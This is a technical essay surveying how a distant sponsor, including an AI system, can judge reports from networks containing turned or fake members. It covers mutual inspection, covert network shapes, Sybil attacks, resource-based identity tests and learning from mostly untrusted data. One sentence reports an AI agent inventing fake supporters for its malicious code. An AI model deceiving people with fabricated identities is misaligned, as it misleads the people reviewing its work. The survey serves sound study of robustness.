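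Certainty is a demanding standard, though, and a sponsor might be content with less. In the ring of 100, the sponsor can work out that the ten evenly spaced members are false, since any other explanation needs more than 19 liars. It also knows that at most one arc is false, so a person picked at random from the remaining 90 will be honest at least nine times in ten. Preparata and colleagues had already found something similar for a loop in which each unit tests only the next one. In a loop of 100, the central party can always identify at least one faulty unit if there are no more than 17.

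### How many false members a network can stand

The ring and the expander are extreme cases. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) deals with any network G. It defines the network's critical number, m(G), as the smallest number of false members that can prevent the centre from naming even one honest member.

The controller's plan for the ring gives an upper limit on m(G). This limit is the number of members removed to break the network into pieces plus the size of the largest piece, with the removed members chosen to make the total as small as possible. For the ring of 100, the total is 10 + 9 = 19. Jin and colleagues prove that m(G) is at least half the smallest total, so for the ring it is between 10 and 19.

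They also give a simple method for finding an honest member:

1. Find two linked members, at least one of whom accuses the other, and remove both.
2. Repeat until there are no accusations left.
3. Declare the largest remaining group honest.

Two honest people never accuse each other, so every pair the sponsor removes contains at least one false member. The sponsor may remove some honest people, but never more than the number of false members it removes. For example, if five evenly spaced members of the ring are false and accuse both their neighbours, the sponsor can remove each of them along with the next person clockwise. This leaves five arcs of 18 honest people.

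The method always succeeds if the number of false members is at most half of m(G), and the sponsor doesn't need to know either number. Its running time is proportional to the number of links. When the number of false members is between half of m(G) and m(G), Jin and colleagues have no fast method and conjecture that the problem is NP-hard.

The controller has a harder task, at least in theory, because he has to choose whom to corrupt. Jin and colleagues show that no efficient method can always find a large enough set of agents to corrupt while keeping its size within a fixed multiple of the minimum, m(G), however large that multiple is. The proof assumes the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about how hard it is to find small groups with relatively few links to the rest of a network.

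This hardness result is less reassuring for a sponsor than the paper's title suggests, because the same paper gives an efficient method that comes within a factor proportional to log n of the minimum. The result also concerns the worst cases among large networks. In a ring, the right choice is obvious, and in a network of only a few dozen members, a computer may be able to search for the best choice directly.

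A real controller may not be able to choose whom he turns, since he can turn only the people he catches. That could help the sponsor considerably. If the controller caught 19 people who sat side by side in the ring, the other 81 would all vouch for each other and the sponsor would know they were honest. All of this still depends on honest inspectors being able to judge their fellow inspectors, which Jin and colleagues themselves doubt.

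### Secrecy removes the inspections

To inspect a colleague, an operative has to know that he exists and learn something about what he does. Secret organisations try to prevent this through compartmentation, which means keeping members ignorant of each other so that one arrest doesn't lead to many more. The danger is real, as British intelligence showed in the Second World War when it reached other German agents through a doubled operative codenamed SNOW.

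Arrests can therefore spread along the same links that make inspection possible. The table compares five ways to arrange 100 people, assuming that each person inspects everyone he knows.

| Arrangement | Pairs who know each other | Most people that one arrested member could name | Critical number m(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anybody | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 separate pairs | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| One go-between who knows everybody | 99 | 99 | 2 |
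| Ring | 100 | 2 | 10 to 19 |
| Everybody knows everybody | 4,950 | 99 | 50 |

With separate pairs, two false members of the same pair can vouch for each other just as the members of the 49 honest pairs do. With a go-between, the controller needs him and one other person. The go-between accuses everybody and everybody accuses him, so the sponsor can't tell which of the others is his accomplice.

An expander limits how many contacts each member needs, but the same property that helps members inspect one another also puts them in danger. Suppose the police arrest one member, and everyone they arrest names all his contacts. In a ring, they find two more people at each step and have 13 after six steps. In the expander of 1,000 described earlier, every group of up to 100 has more outside contacts than members, so the number of people arrested more than doubles at each step and is at least 127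 after six. Alon and colleagues prove a similar detection result for one-way inspections, but the inspector must still know whom he is inspecting.

Researchers who study covert networks usually describe the problem as a conflict between secrecy and efficiency, which Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, call a constant dilemma for every covert organisation. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes models that multiply a score for secrecy by a score for information flow. If the risk of detection is low, the product is highest when everyone communicates with everyone. If an opponent can intercept messages, a star is best. If it matters how central each member is, rings, wheels and cells are best.

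The ring also does well when the aim is to hide a leader. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2020), in *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks*, model a leader who designs a network and hides in it from a seeker. The seeker can inspect one member, and finds the leader if the leader is that member or one of that member's contacts. In a ring of 100, the chance of this is 3 per cent. It falls to 2 per cent if half the members form a core and each of the others knows one person in it, but a seeker who misses then does more damage, because removing a core member also cuts off the person who depended on that member. A leader who cares most about keeping the network whole should choose the ring. Secrecy can therefore favour a shape that is very poor for mutual inspection in a large network.

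*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) comes closer to the sponsor's problem because members in its model benefit from knowing about each other. A member who reveals his identity or whereabouts to a colleague gives that colleague power to punish him, which makes him more likely to cooperate. But if the authorities catch the colleague, they also find the member who confided in him. If all members run similar risks, the best arrangement is either no links or separate pairs, but if the risks differ greatly, it is a hierarchy around the one or two people least likely to be caught.

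No links, separate pairs and a single central figure have the lowest critical numbers in the table, and one or two false members are enough to defeat mutual inspection in each. Baccara and Bar-Isaac also find that the authorities can exploit the members' caution. If investigating everyone equally would lead the members to form pairs, the authorities do better to leave one member alone and investigate the rest equally, because the others will then organise around him in a less efficient hierarchy.

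In both of these models, the opponent catches operatives but does not turn them. The models therefore leave out the benefit of links in exposing an operative who has been turned. Including that benefit would presumably favour networks with more contact between members.

Real networks are also more varied than the theory implies. Crossley, writing for the security research centre CREST, notes that early researchers expected members' wish to avoid detection to produce particular structures, but empirical studies find that structures vary with strategy and conditions. Bloch and colleagues cite the contrast between the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had long chains and no central figure, and a Canadian drug-trafficking network that clustered around a core.

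A sponsor can therefore choose to let its operatives know each other and accept the greater risk from arrests. An AI sponsor that hired strangers for single errands through a public platform would probably start at the top of the table, because its reporters would never have met and could tell it nothing about each other.

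## The view that counting sources fails when identities are free

An AI sponsor that hires strangers through a platform may not know how many strangers it has hired. Every threshold so far is a count of participants, whether 3f + 1 generals, 2f + 1 reporters or 501 honest members out of 1,000. But a distant sponsor deals only with names, accounts and signatures. It can use a threshold only if it knows that each name belongs to a different participant.

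Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that unknown participants in a large network have no practical way to prove they are distinct from one another unless a trusted authority vouches for them. The attack is named after a 1973 book about a woman said to have multiple personalities.

### A model that favours the defender

In Douceur's model, correct and faulty entities communicate by broadcasting messages. A correct entity follows the rules and presents one identity, while a faulty one may do anything its resources allow, including presenting several. One correct entity must decide which identities to accept, ideally all the genuine ones and none of the counterfeits.

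Douceur's model assumes conditions more favorable to the defender than those of any real network. Every message reaches every correct entity within a limited time, and an adversary can't jam the channel to silence honest participants or break the cryptography to impersonate them. Douceur chose these conditions because a negative result is stronger if it holds even with these advantages.

Douceur's model leaves out direct links. If a separate cable ran to each entity, the sponsor could count the cables, but whoever laid them would be acting as an identifying authority.

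Without such an authority, the sponsor can learn whether two identities are distinct only from its own tests or from identities it has already accepted. Douceur proves four lemmas about what these two methods can achieve.

### Tests that the sponsor runs itself

One entity can write any number of letters in different styles, so the letters can't establish how many senders there are. Douceur says the only direct evidence that senders are distinct is their completion of a task that a single entity could not do alone. The sponsor can require them to reply quickly, store a large amount of data, or perform a calculation.

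For the calculation, the sponsor sends each identity a different random number. The identity must find values to place before and after that number so that a hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably, gives an output ending in a required number of zeros. It can find these values only by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but the sponsor can check an answer in one step.

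Lemma 1 shows that an entity with ρ (rho) times the minimum resources can hold ρ identities, rounded down. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest entity, one with only the minimum, to pass. Five such entities could present five identities between them, and one entity with the same total resources can do whatever they could, so it can pass as five.

Real differences in speed can be far larger than a factor of five. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one high-end graphics card can solve hash puzzles about 3,500 times as fast as an ordinary processor core, and that a machine built for the purpose is about 65 million times as fast.

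By Lemma 2, a single entity can present any number of identities if the sponsor tests them one after another, because it can reuse the same resources for each test. Similarly, if a club admits anyone who can show £1,000, a man can join under one name on Monday and show the same money to join under another on Tuesday.

Storage is a partial exception. The sponsor can keep asking each identity for new excerpts of the data it agreed to store, and drop any identity that can't produce them. But the test works only if the data fills most of an honest entity's storage, which leaves little room for other work.

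### Tests that other members run

A sponsor that can't test everybody at once might accept a newcomer if at least q existing members vouch for them.

Lemma 3 shows how a false group can exploit this. If q is ten, ten false members can vouch for any number of people who don't exist. Three false members are enough if their combined resources equal those of thirteen minimal entities. Each can hold one identity for every whole unit of resource it has, which leaves less than one unit unused. Together they leave less than three of the thirteen units unused, so they can hold at least ten identities and use them to vouch for any number of others.

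If a secret network lets any operative bring in recruits on his own, q is one. One double agent can then add as many sources as he can keep up correspondence for. British-run agents did this to German intelligence.

Replacing vouchers with a reputation score may not help. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that no symmetric reputation system, meaning one that treats all members alike, is safe from Sybil attacks, although some asymmetric systems are.

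Lemma 4 shows that an adversary can deceive vouchers who are all honest. Suppose there are 100 honest members, a newcomer needs ten vouchers, and the members run their tests at different times. An adversary with only the minimum resources divides the members into ten groups of ten. It passes the first group's tests under one name, then uses the same resources to pass the next group's tests under another. It ends up with ten identities, each sincerely vouched for by ten members.

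Requiring 51 vouchers would prevent this if each member tested all its applicants at the same time. Any two identities would then share at least two vouchers, and the adversary could not pass those vouchers' tests under both names at once. But every newcomer would have to pass tests from more than half the network.

Douceur found a way for an honest applicant to answer many testers at once. The applicant can join all their random numbers into one string and solve a single puzzle that satisfies every tester. If a cheat uses one solution for several names, the tester will see the same string in each answer. Storage tests probably have no such shortcut, because data stored for one tester takes up space needed for another's.

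### What extra identities do to a threshold

If each faulty entity can hold g identities, Douceur divides the system's fault threshold by g. If each faulty entity holds five identities, a system that tolerates faults in one third of its identities can tolerate faults in only one fifteenth of its entities.

This is slightly too cautious, because the extra identities also increase the total. Ten honest entities and one false entity with five identities make fifteen identities, and a third of those are false. The exact limit is therefore one false entity in eleven. The table gives the limits for other numbers of identities.

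| Identities per false entity (g) | Douceur's rule, for a threshold of 1/3 | Exact limit, for a threshold of 1/3 | Exact limit, for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/15 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/30 | 1/21 | 1/11 |
| 100 | 1/300 | 1/201 | 1/101 |

In the bridge example, suppose five honest people report that the bridge is open, and one adversary uses six accounts to report that it is closed. The sponsor counts eleven reporters, enough for a majority vote to withstand five liars, and concludes by six votes to five that the bridge is closed. Only one of the six people is lying, so if the sponsor could count people instead of accounts, it would get the right answer by five votes to one.

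### When no share of liars is small enough

Peers who must agree among themselves are in a worse position. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) prove in *Permissionless Consensus* that if identities are free and unlimited, no procedure can guarantee agreement, however small the share of false members it must tolerate.

Their proof can be told with 100 peers and a bridge. The honest peers must all give the same answer, and if all 100 peers saw the same thing, that must be the answer. Consider three situations:

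1. Everyone sees that the bridge is open. One peer is false and invents 99 people who say it is closed. The honest peers must answer "open".
2. Anna, who is honest, sees an open bridge, and the other 98 honest peers see a closed one. The false peer invents 98 people who say "open" and one who says "closed". Anna again has 99 names on each side, counting her own, and can't tell this from situation 1. She answers "open", and the other honest peers must give the same answer.
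3. Everyone sees that the bridge is closed, but Anna is now false as well and behaves exactly as she did in situation 2. The 98 honest peers receive the same messages as before, so they answer "open", although all 100 peers saw a closed bridge.

Two false peers in 100 are therefore enough to defeat any procedure, and the same argument works with two in a million. Knowing that there are only 100 peers doesn't help them, because they see 198 names and can't tell which are real. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden stress that the proof depends on unlimited identities, and cite work showing that agreement becomes possible, under suitable conditions, when each participant has only one identity.

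### What Douceur proved

Douceur's lemmas show what an adversary with given resources can do, but not that every Sybil attack will succeed or stay hidden. AISI caught an AI agent inventing supporters for its malicious code, and the maintainer refused the code even though the agent had several identities. Douceur also accepts that some systems may tolerate a reduced threshold.

The conclusion is that, without an identifying authority, the sponsor's belief that its reporters are distinct rests on an assumption about the adversary's resources. For resource tests to work properly, Douceur requires three conditions:

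- All entities have nearly the same resources.
- All of them test all identities at the same time.
- The number of vouchers required is greater than the number of faulty entities in the system.

He claims, without proof, that no large system can meet these conditions. This is a judgement about real networks, and it may be too pessimistic for a network of eleven people.

The authority need not be an official registry. Some systems of the time identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that oversees those addresses. Douceur warned that changing the address system for unrelated reasons could remove the protection. An authority must also ensure that each entity gets only one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate the attacks completely, but notes that he offers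 no method of ensuring this.

Bazzi and Konjevod, in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, point out that the model leaves out the physical locations of real entities. Suppose two honest computers are 1,000 kilometres apart and the only cheat is less than 500 kilometres from the first. The cheat can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it can't make a signal travel faster, so none of its identities can appear to be within 500 kilometres of the second computer.

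If twenty names are shown to be within 500 kilometres of the first computer and another twenty within 500 kilometres of the second, the cheat can be behind names in only one of the groups. The sponsor then knows it has at least twenty distinct entities, although it doesn't know which twenty. That may be enough, since its aim is to have enough independent sources. Bazzi and Konjevod put no limit on the cheat's computing power, but they rely on assumptions about where cheats are and how many of the measuring computers are honest. In this simple version, a cheat with machines in both places could fill both groups.

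### Counting resources instead of identities

The main reply to Douceur is that a system can tolerate Sybils if identities are not free. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems*, note that an adversary may have unlimited identities but usually has limited machines, bandwidth or human labour. If each identity must use up some of these, the adversary's share of identities should stay roughly in line with its share of the resource.

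Cryptocurrencies make the number of identities irrelevant. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which participants compete to solve hash puzzles and their influence depends on their computing power. An adversary who divides its computers among a thousand names makes no more guesses per second. Ethereum uses proof of stake, in which influence depends on how much of the currency a participant has locked up. An adversary with 1,000 coins gains no influence by splitting them among 100 accounts.

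The old thresholds then apply to shares of a resource. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden report that agreement is possible, at least with high probability, if the adversary has less than half of the resource and messages arrive within a known time. They also show that when delays are unpredictable, a proof-of-stake system can work if the adversary has less than a third of the stake and the honest stakeholders stay active.

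Proof of work uses a lot of electricity. Gupta and colleagues put Bitcoin's consumption in May 2020 at about 58 terawatt-hours a year, similar to Bangladesh's. They describe newer methods in which the resources honest members use grow only with the square root of the resources the adversary uses, so if a heavy attack becomes a hundred times larger, honest members use about ten times as much. Proof of stake measures a resource without using it up, but works only if everyone can see who holds what.

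An entry fee has a different weakness, because the adversary pays it once and can use the identity for years. Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov, in *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems*, therefore propose that members regularly retest one another. They found that if members choose at random whom to test, some honest members will receive more tests than they can handle and lose their places. False members can also overload a chosen victim.

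Repeated tests have to require substantial computation as well as be frequent. When Maleki and colleagues required each identity only to sign a message every two seconds, one laptop core kept about 80,000 identities active. They then required a calculation whose steps must run one after another, so that extra processors can't speed it up. They also set a common deadline, as Douceur's second lemma requires. Each core could then keep only one identity active. They estimate that the fastest ordinary processors have a two- to eightfold advantage over the slowest that honest members use, compared with a factor of thousands or millions for hash puzzles.

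With a sevenfold advantage, an attacker would need about 143,000 processor cores running at once to maintain a million identities. That could deter an attack on a large computer network. But the adversary in the bridge example has only six accounts, and one fast core could keep them all active.

The price also has to apply separately to each identity. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, study resources that several identities can share. If a phone number costs $10 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs a further $1, then each false account costs $3. A system designer who overlooks the sharing might estimate $11. Using published prices, they calculate that this simpler estimate overstates the adversary's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also examine Tor, an anonymity network, which in 2023 raised its limit on relays per internet address from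 two to eight. In their model, this made it 8 to 72 per cent cheaper to take over a quarter of the network's directories of hidden services.

This reply has a more basic problem for a sponsor. Bitcoin's participants need to agree on a record of payments, and the system works if honest participants control most of the computing power. But having more computing power or money doesn't make a reporter more likely to have seen a bridge. If the controller works for a government, he can probably outspend every honest reporter in the town, so a sponsor that gave more weight to reporters with more resources would give more weight to him.

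## The view that a few independent facts can outweigh a majority

Some researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of how to draw conclusions from data, assume that the sponsor's resource is a few facts it has established for itself, rather than money or computing power. They ask how much those facts let the sponsor learn from a large body of mostly false reports.

Even a minority of honest reports limits the number of accounts the sponsor has to consider seriously, and the sponsor can then use a little ground truth to identify the correct one.

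### A short list with one true answer

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, consider a set of observations of which only a share α is honest. An adversary who has seen the honest observations chooses the rest. If α is one half, the adversary could copy the honest observations and shift every value by the same amount. The learner then could not tell which half is honest, as with the two camps of five who accused each other.

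Charikar and colleagues respond by letting a method return a short list of candidate answers instead of a single one. In this approach, called *list-decodable learning*, the method succeeds if at least one candidate is close to the truth.

The list can be short because the adversary can make only a few false answers look as well supported as the true one. False observations that resemble the honest ones can shift the answer only slightly, and those that look very different form a group of their own, which the method can treat separately. To support a false answer as well as the true one, such a group must be about as large as the honest group. When α is 0.3, at most three separate groups can each hold 30 per cent of the data. In the problems that suit this approach, the list has roughly 1/α entries. One entry is enough for estimating an average if at least 51 per cent of the data is honest.

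The approach works poorly for some problems. Charikar and colleagues concede that their bound guarantees almost nothing when the task is to find the line that divides two classes of points.

In the *semi-verified model*, the learner also has a few observations that it knows to be genuine. Charikar and colleagues expect that on the order of log(m) of these will be enough for the learner to pick the right answer from a list of m. If each one rules out half of the remaining answers, the learner needs three for a list of eight and ten for a list of a thousand.

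The two models are closely related. Suppose a learner could solve a problem with three verified observations but has none. It can draw three observations at random from the untrusted data, treat them as verified, and record the answer. Repeating this produces a list of answers, though a longer one. All three observations in a draw will be honest with probability α³, or 0.027 when α is 0.3, so about one draw in 37 should produce a sound answer.

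The approach also works on networks in which members vouch for each other. Mutual inspection needed an honest majority, but the method of Charikar and colleagues can handle an honest minority, provided honest members vouch for one another more often than for outsiders. It returns a few candidate groups, one of which roughly matches the honest members. If α is the honest fraction of the network, each member needs a number of links proportional to 1/α³, which is about 37 when α is 0.3, ignoring constants and logarithms.

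Sybil attacks do less damage when stories can be checked against independent facts than when reporters vote. Suppose five honest reporters always agree, and one adversary uses 95 accounts. The adversary would win a majority vote, but the hundred accounts can form at most twenty groups of five, each with its own story. If every check eliminated half of the stories, five checks would leave only the true one. Even if each check eliminated only one story, nineteen checks on disputed questions would be enough. An adversary with unlimited accounts could still add stories faster than the sponsor could check them.

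### When most of the raters are false

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies this reasoning to people. A manager hires n workers to rate n items and wants to pick the best ones. At least αn of the workers are reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave. For a sponsor, an item could be a claim about the world, with a quality of 1 if true and 0 if false.

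The idea behind the method has three steps:

1. The manager groups the workers by their ratings. Reliable workers roughly agree about which items are good, so they should form one large group of at least αn people.
2. No more than 1/α separate groups of that size can exist, so the manager has only a few to consider.
3. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items in person, compares each large group with those ratings, and keeps the group that matches best.

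Forming the groups is the difficult part, because each worker rates only a few items. Two workers will almost certainly have none in common, so the manager can't compare them directly. Steinhardt and colleagues imagine a complete table of ratings with a row for each worker. The reliable workers' rows would be nearly identical, so the method is designed to fill in the table with few distinct patterns while still fitting the ratings received. It also limits how many items can be marked good in each row. Without that limit, a cheat who gave top marks to a random half of the items would have more influence than an honest worker who gave them only to the few that deserved them.

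The manager needs ratings of his own when fewer than half of the workers are reliable. Suppose 30 workers in 100 are reliable. The adversary can have 30 of the workers he controls copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but shuffle which items the ratings belong to, and he can do the same with another 30. The manager then has three groups of equal size whose members agree with each other equally well, and more ratings from the same workers would only repeat the pattern.

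Steinhardt and colleagues give formulas for the amount of work. Let β (beta) be the share of items the manager wants to select, and let ε (epsilon) be the tolerance, meaning how far the average quality of the selection may fall below the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

- The manager must check about 1/(βε²) items.
- Each worker must rate about 1/(βα³ε⁴) items.

If α is 0.3, half of the items are good, and the tolerance is 0.2, the manager must make 1/(0.5 × 0.04), or 50 checks. Each worker must make 1/(0.5 × 0.027 × 0.0016), or about 46,000 ratings.

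The manager needs 50 checks because judging an average to within 0.2 takes about 1/0.2², or 25, noisy observations, and only half of the items the manager picks at random will belong to any one camp's selection. The number of checks doesn't grow with the number of workers or items, and Steinhardt and colleagues show that it is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

They say the figure for the workers is probably not optimal. They are tempted to hope for something nearer 1/ε² divided by the smaller of α and β, but have no proof. The table, which assumes that half of the items are good, shows how much difference this would make.

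| Honest share (α) | Tolerance (ε) | Manager's checks | Ratings per worker, proved sufficient | Ratings per worker, hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 11 | 0.2 | 50 | 13,000 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 50 | 46,000 | 83 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 200 | 741,000 | 333 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 | 1,250,000 | 250 |

A worker cannot rate 46,000 different items unless at least that many exist. The theorem also requires more ratings from each worker when items outnumber workers, so it does not apply to a network with fewer than about 46,000 workers. A sponsor with eleven reporters can use only the theorem's underlying idea.

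### Fewer ratings, more raters

Later researchers reduced the burden on each worker by changing the problem's assumptions. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) assumes that there are far more workers than items and that each worker judges only r items as true or false.

Suppose r is two. Each pair of items has four possible patterns of answers. If 30 per cent of workers are honest and never make mistakes, the true pattern gets at least 30 per cent of the answers for that pair. At least one pattern always gets a quarter or less, and the sponsor can rule out every such pattern. Doing this for every pair leaves a small number of broadly different sets of answers, and the sponsor chooses among them with a few checks.

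In general, the honest share has to exceed 1/2^r, where r is the number of items each worker judges. With ten items each, one honest worker in a thousand is enough. Below the limit, the false workers can arrange their answers so that every pattern is equally common, and the data then contain no information. Honest mistakes raise the requirement somewhat. If honest workers make up 30 per cent of the total and are right 80 per cent of the time, each worker must judge three items instead of two.

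This requires an enormous number of workers, on the order of the number of items raised to the power r. For 1,000 items and two ratings per worker, that is about a million people. For just 100 items and ten ratings per worker, it is 10²⁰, many more people than have ever lived. The number of checks doesn't depend on the number of items, but it grows quickly with r. If a fifth of the final answers may be wrong, the fast method needs about 80 checks with two ratings per worker and about five million with ten, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Meister and Valiant also describe a much slower method that would need only about 50 checks with ten ratings per worker.

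Zeng and Shen (2023) make an argument more useful to a small network in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*. In their model, workers label examples from which a computer learns a general rule, and most of the workers may be malicious. Zeng and Shen observe that if the malicious workers answer falsely, a check will expose many of them at once, and that they do no harm if they answer correctly.

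A simplified version has 100 workers who all answer every question, 30 of them honest and always right. If more than 70 give the same answer, at least one of them is honest, so the answer is correct. Otherwise, at least 30 workers are on each side. The sponsor then checks the question and dismisses everyone who got it wrong, which removes at least 30 dishonest workers. A second check of this kind leaves at most ten dishonest workers, so the honest ones are in the majority.

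Zeng and Shen prove that a fixed number of checks is enough however many examples the computer needs. They allow honest workers to make very few mistakes. If 30 per cent of the workers are honest, each of them has to be right more than 98 per cent of the time on every kind of question.

Earlier methods for estimating an average returned about 1/α candidates, but even the best candidate could be some way from the truth. Most recently, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) showed that a longer list can contain a candidate as accurate as the learner likes. The necessary length is roughly exp(log²(1/α)/ε²), where ε is now the permitted error, and the paper proves that no method can do much better.

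Halving the permitted error raises the length of the list to about its fourth power, so a list of ten candidates becomes a list of 10,000. The number of trusted observations needed rises only about sixteenfold, but the efficient method that Chen and colleagues describe needs an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with the length of the list. Their result also applies only when honest observations scatter around the truth in a bell curve of known width. That might describe several estimates of the distance to a column of tanks, but not yes-or-no answers about a bridge.

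### Five honest reporters and six false ones

Suppose six of the eleven reporters near the bridge are false, and the other five are honest and always see correctly. The six can outvote the five in a majority vote, but if the sponsor knows that at least five reporters are honest, it can use Zeng and Shen's argument.

When seven or more reporters agree, at least one of them is honest, so their answer is right and the sponsor can dismiss anyone who disagreed. Only a split of six to five leaves any doubt. If the split occurs on a question the sponsor can check, such as whether a train arrived yesterday, everyone who gave the wrong answer must be a liar. The sponsor then dismisses at least five people and keeps at most one liar alongside the five honest reporters. From then on, a simple majority is always right, including on the question about the bridge.

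One independent fact let the sponsor settle a question that counting reports could not. The sponsor didn't need to know whether the six false reporters were six people or one person with six accounts.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives a precise result about how much a learner can infer from a single fact. The learner has to decide which of two models makes better predictions, but finding the true answer in any one case takes a lot of work, perhaps a laboratory experiment. One of two powerful advisers is honest, but the learner doesn't know which. In the simplest version, the learner sends both advisers the same list of cases. If they disagree about any value, the learner establishes that one value for itself and then relies on whichever adviser was right.

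With a more elaborate version, the learner can choose a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than the better model's, even when the two differ in very few cases. It consults the ground truth only once, whereas with a single adviser it could not trust, it would have to do so in almost every case. A rival source is therefore very valuable even to a sponsor that doesn't know which of the two to believe, because the sponsor can check where they disagree.

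### What the checks depend on

All of these results require some of the reporters to be honest. If all eleven work for the controller, a check can expose those who lied about the train, but the sponsor will learn nothing about the bridge from whoever is left. The sponsor also needs a rough idea of the honest share, since that determines how large a group must be to be worth checking.

The honest reporters' mistakes must also be independent. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60 per cent of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, and nobody had corrupted the respondents. If honest reporters share a mistaken belief and the sponsor checks that question, it will dismiss them and keep the liars.

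A single check is unreliable even if the reporters' mistakes are independent. If each of the five honest reporters is right 80 per cent of the time, all five will be right about the train only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the time, so the sponsor would dismiss at least one honest person two times in three. The sponsor should instead score each group over many checks, which is why Steinhardt and colleagues ask for dozens.

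Finally, the controller must not be able to foresee or influence the checks. If he knows which questions the sponsor will check, his reporters can answer those truthfully and lie about the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager rate items only after all the workers have finished, so the workers cannot adapt to the ratings. Choosing the items at random serves the same purpose. Neither precaution helps if the controller can stage what the sponsor sees, because the sponsor's check then becomes another report from the controller.

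### The reporter who is truthful until the decisive report

The controller can defeat this approach by waiting. Suppose all eleven reporters have answered 999 questions truthfully. On the day an army needs the bridge, the six false reporters say it is open and the five honest ones say it is closed. The sponsor cannot tell the two groups apart by checking the earlier answers, because all of them were true.

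The theorems still hold in this case, but they guarantee a good result on average, and the sponsor cares about one particular item. In Steinhardt and colleagues' example, a tolerance of 0.2 means that one in five of the claims the manager accepts as true may be false. One lie in a thousand is well within that tolerance, even if it concerns the item the sponsor cares about.

Meister and Valiant illustrate the difference with an example in which the untrusted data establish that at most one of 1,000 claims is false, without showing which. The sponsor then has at least 99.9 per cent of the answers right without checking any. But to get every answer right, it has to look for a false claim, and 50 random checks have only a 5 per cent chance of finding it, if there is one. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the number of claims.

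Canetti and colleagues prove a similar limit for a learner that can't choose which facts it gets. To reduce its error to one in 1,000, it needs at least about 1,000 facts, even with an honest adviser. Their method avoids this limit by letting the learner check the exact point in dispute.

Defenders of this view can fairly reply that the sponsor can see its reporters have split six to five over the bridge, so it knows what to check. If it can't see the bridge, it may be able to check a consequence on which the two camps must also disagree, such as whether traffic has moved to another crossing. This is probably the best use of a single fact. Its value depends on what the sponsor can find out in time, which is a practical question for an AI system. The controller will prefer a lie whose consequences nobody can check before it is too late.

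The attacker also has to give the sponsor 999 true reports before the false one, because his reporters must truthfully answer every question that the sponsor might check. Whether the deception is still worthwhile depends on how much the last report matters.

Economists have studied when such patience is worthwhile. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can be judged only by their actions. The second person becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then gains by exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how states manage and exploit intelligence sources, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in such models.

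Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treats a double agent as a resource for surprise, like a broken code. Using the resource usually risks revealing it, so its owner has reason to save it until the stakes are high. But if he waits too long, the other side may discover the agent first. Axelrod concludes that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. He adds that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the potential for deception. If so, adding more checks may not solve the problem.

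Two recent models are more encouraging for the sponsor. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a seller who can give up a sale today by reporting a product's quality honestly, so that buyers will believe him later. If buyers correct for this, the seller gains nothing by building credibility to exploit later, and he does best to be always honest or always deceptive. However, every sale in the model is worth the same to the seller. A controller saving his operatives for one decisive report values that report far more than all the others, so the result may not apply to him.

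Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, model an agent whom two rival organisations have each coerced into serving them. He survives only while both believe he is worth keeping. One of them gradually learns what kind of agent he is from his effort and from what it can trace back to him, and his position always collapses eventually. The collapse helps the sponsor if it comes before the army reaches the bridge.

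## The view that these models misdescribe human agents

In the basic computing results, each reporter is either honest or false before the first report arrives and stays so. This leaves no place for an agent who serves two rival organisations because each has coerced him. Sceptics can fairly say that the assumption suits a faulty processor better than a frightened man. Modellers have replies to most of the sceptics' objections, but several depend on conditions that people rarely meet.

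### Reporters who change sides

Begoum describes people who would be hard to put in either group. A "redoubled" agent is one whose first service discovers that an opponent has turned him, and persuades him to switch back. "Piston agents" take on the loyalties of whichever side they are visiting.

A fixed f, the assumed maximum number of corrupted reporters, also goes out of date. If the controller turns one of eleven reporters every two months and none returns to honest reporting, he will have six after a year, and a majority vote will no longer be safe.

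Computer scientists have studied *adaptive* adversaries, who watch the procedure run and decide whom to corrupt as it goes. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) gives a procedure that lets peers agree despite such an adversary if he corrupts fewer than a third of them in total, which is the familiar limit. In a large network, an adaptive adversary can force far more rounds than one who has to pick his victims in advance. Against the latter, the number of rounds needs to grow only with the logarithm of the network's size.

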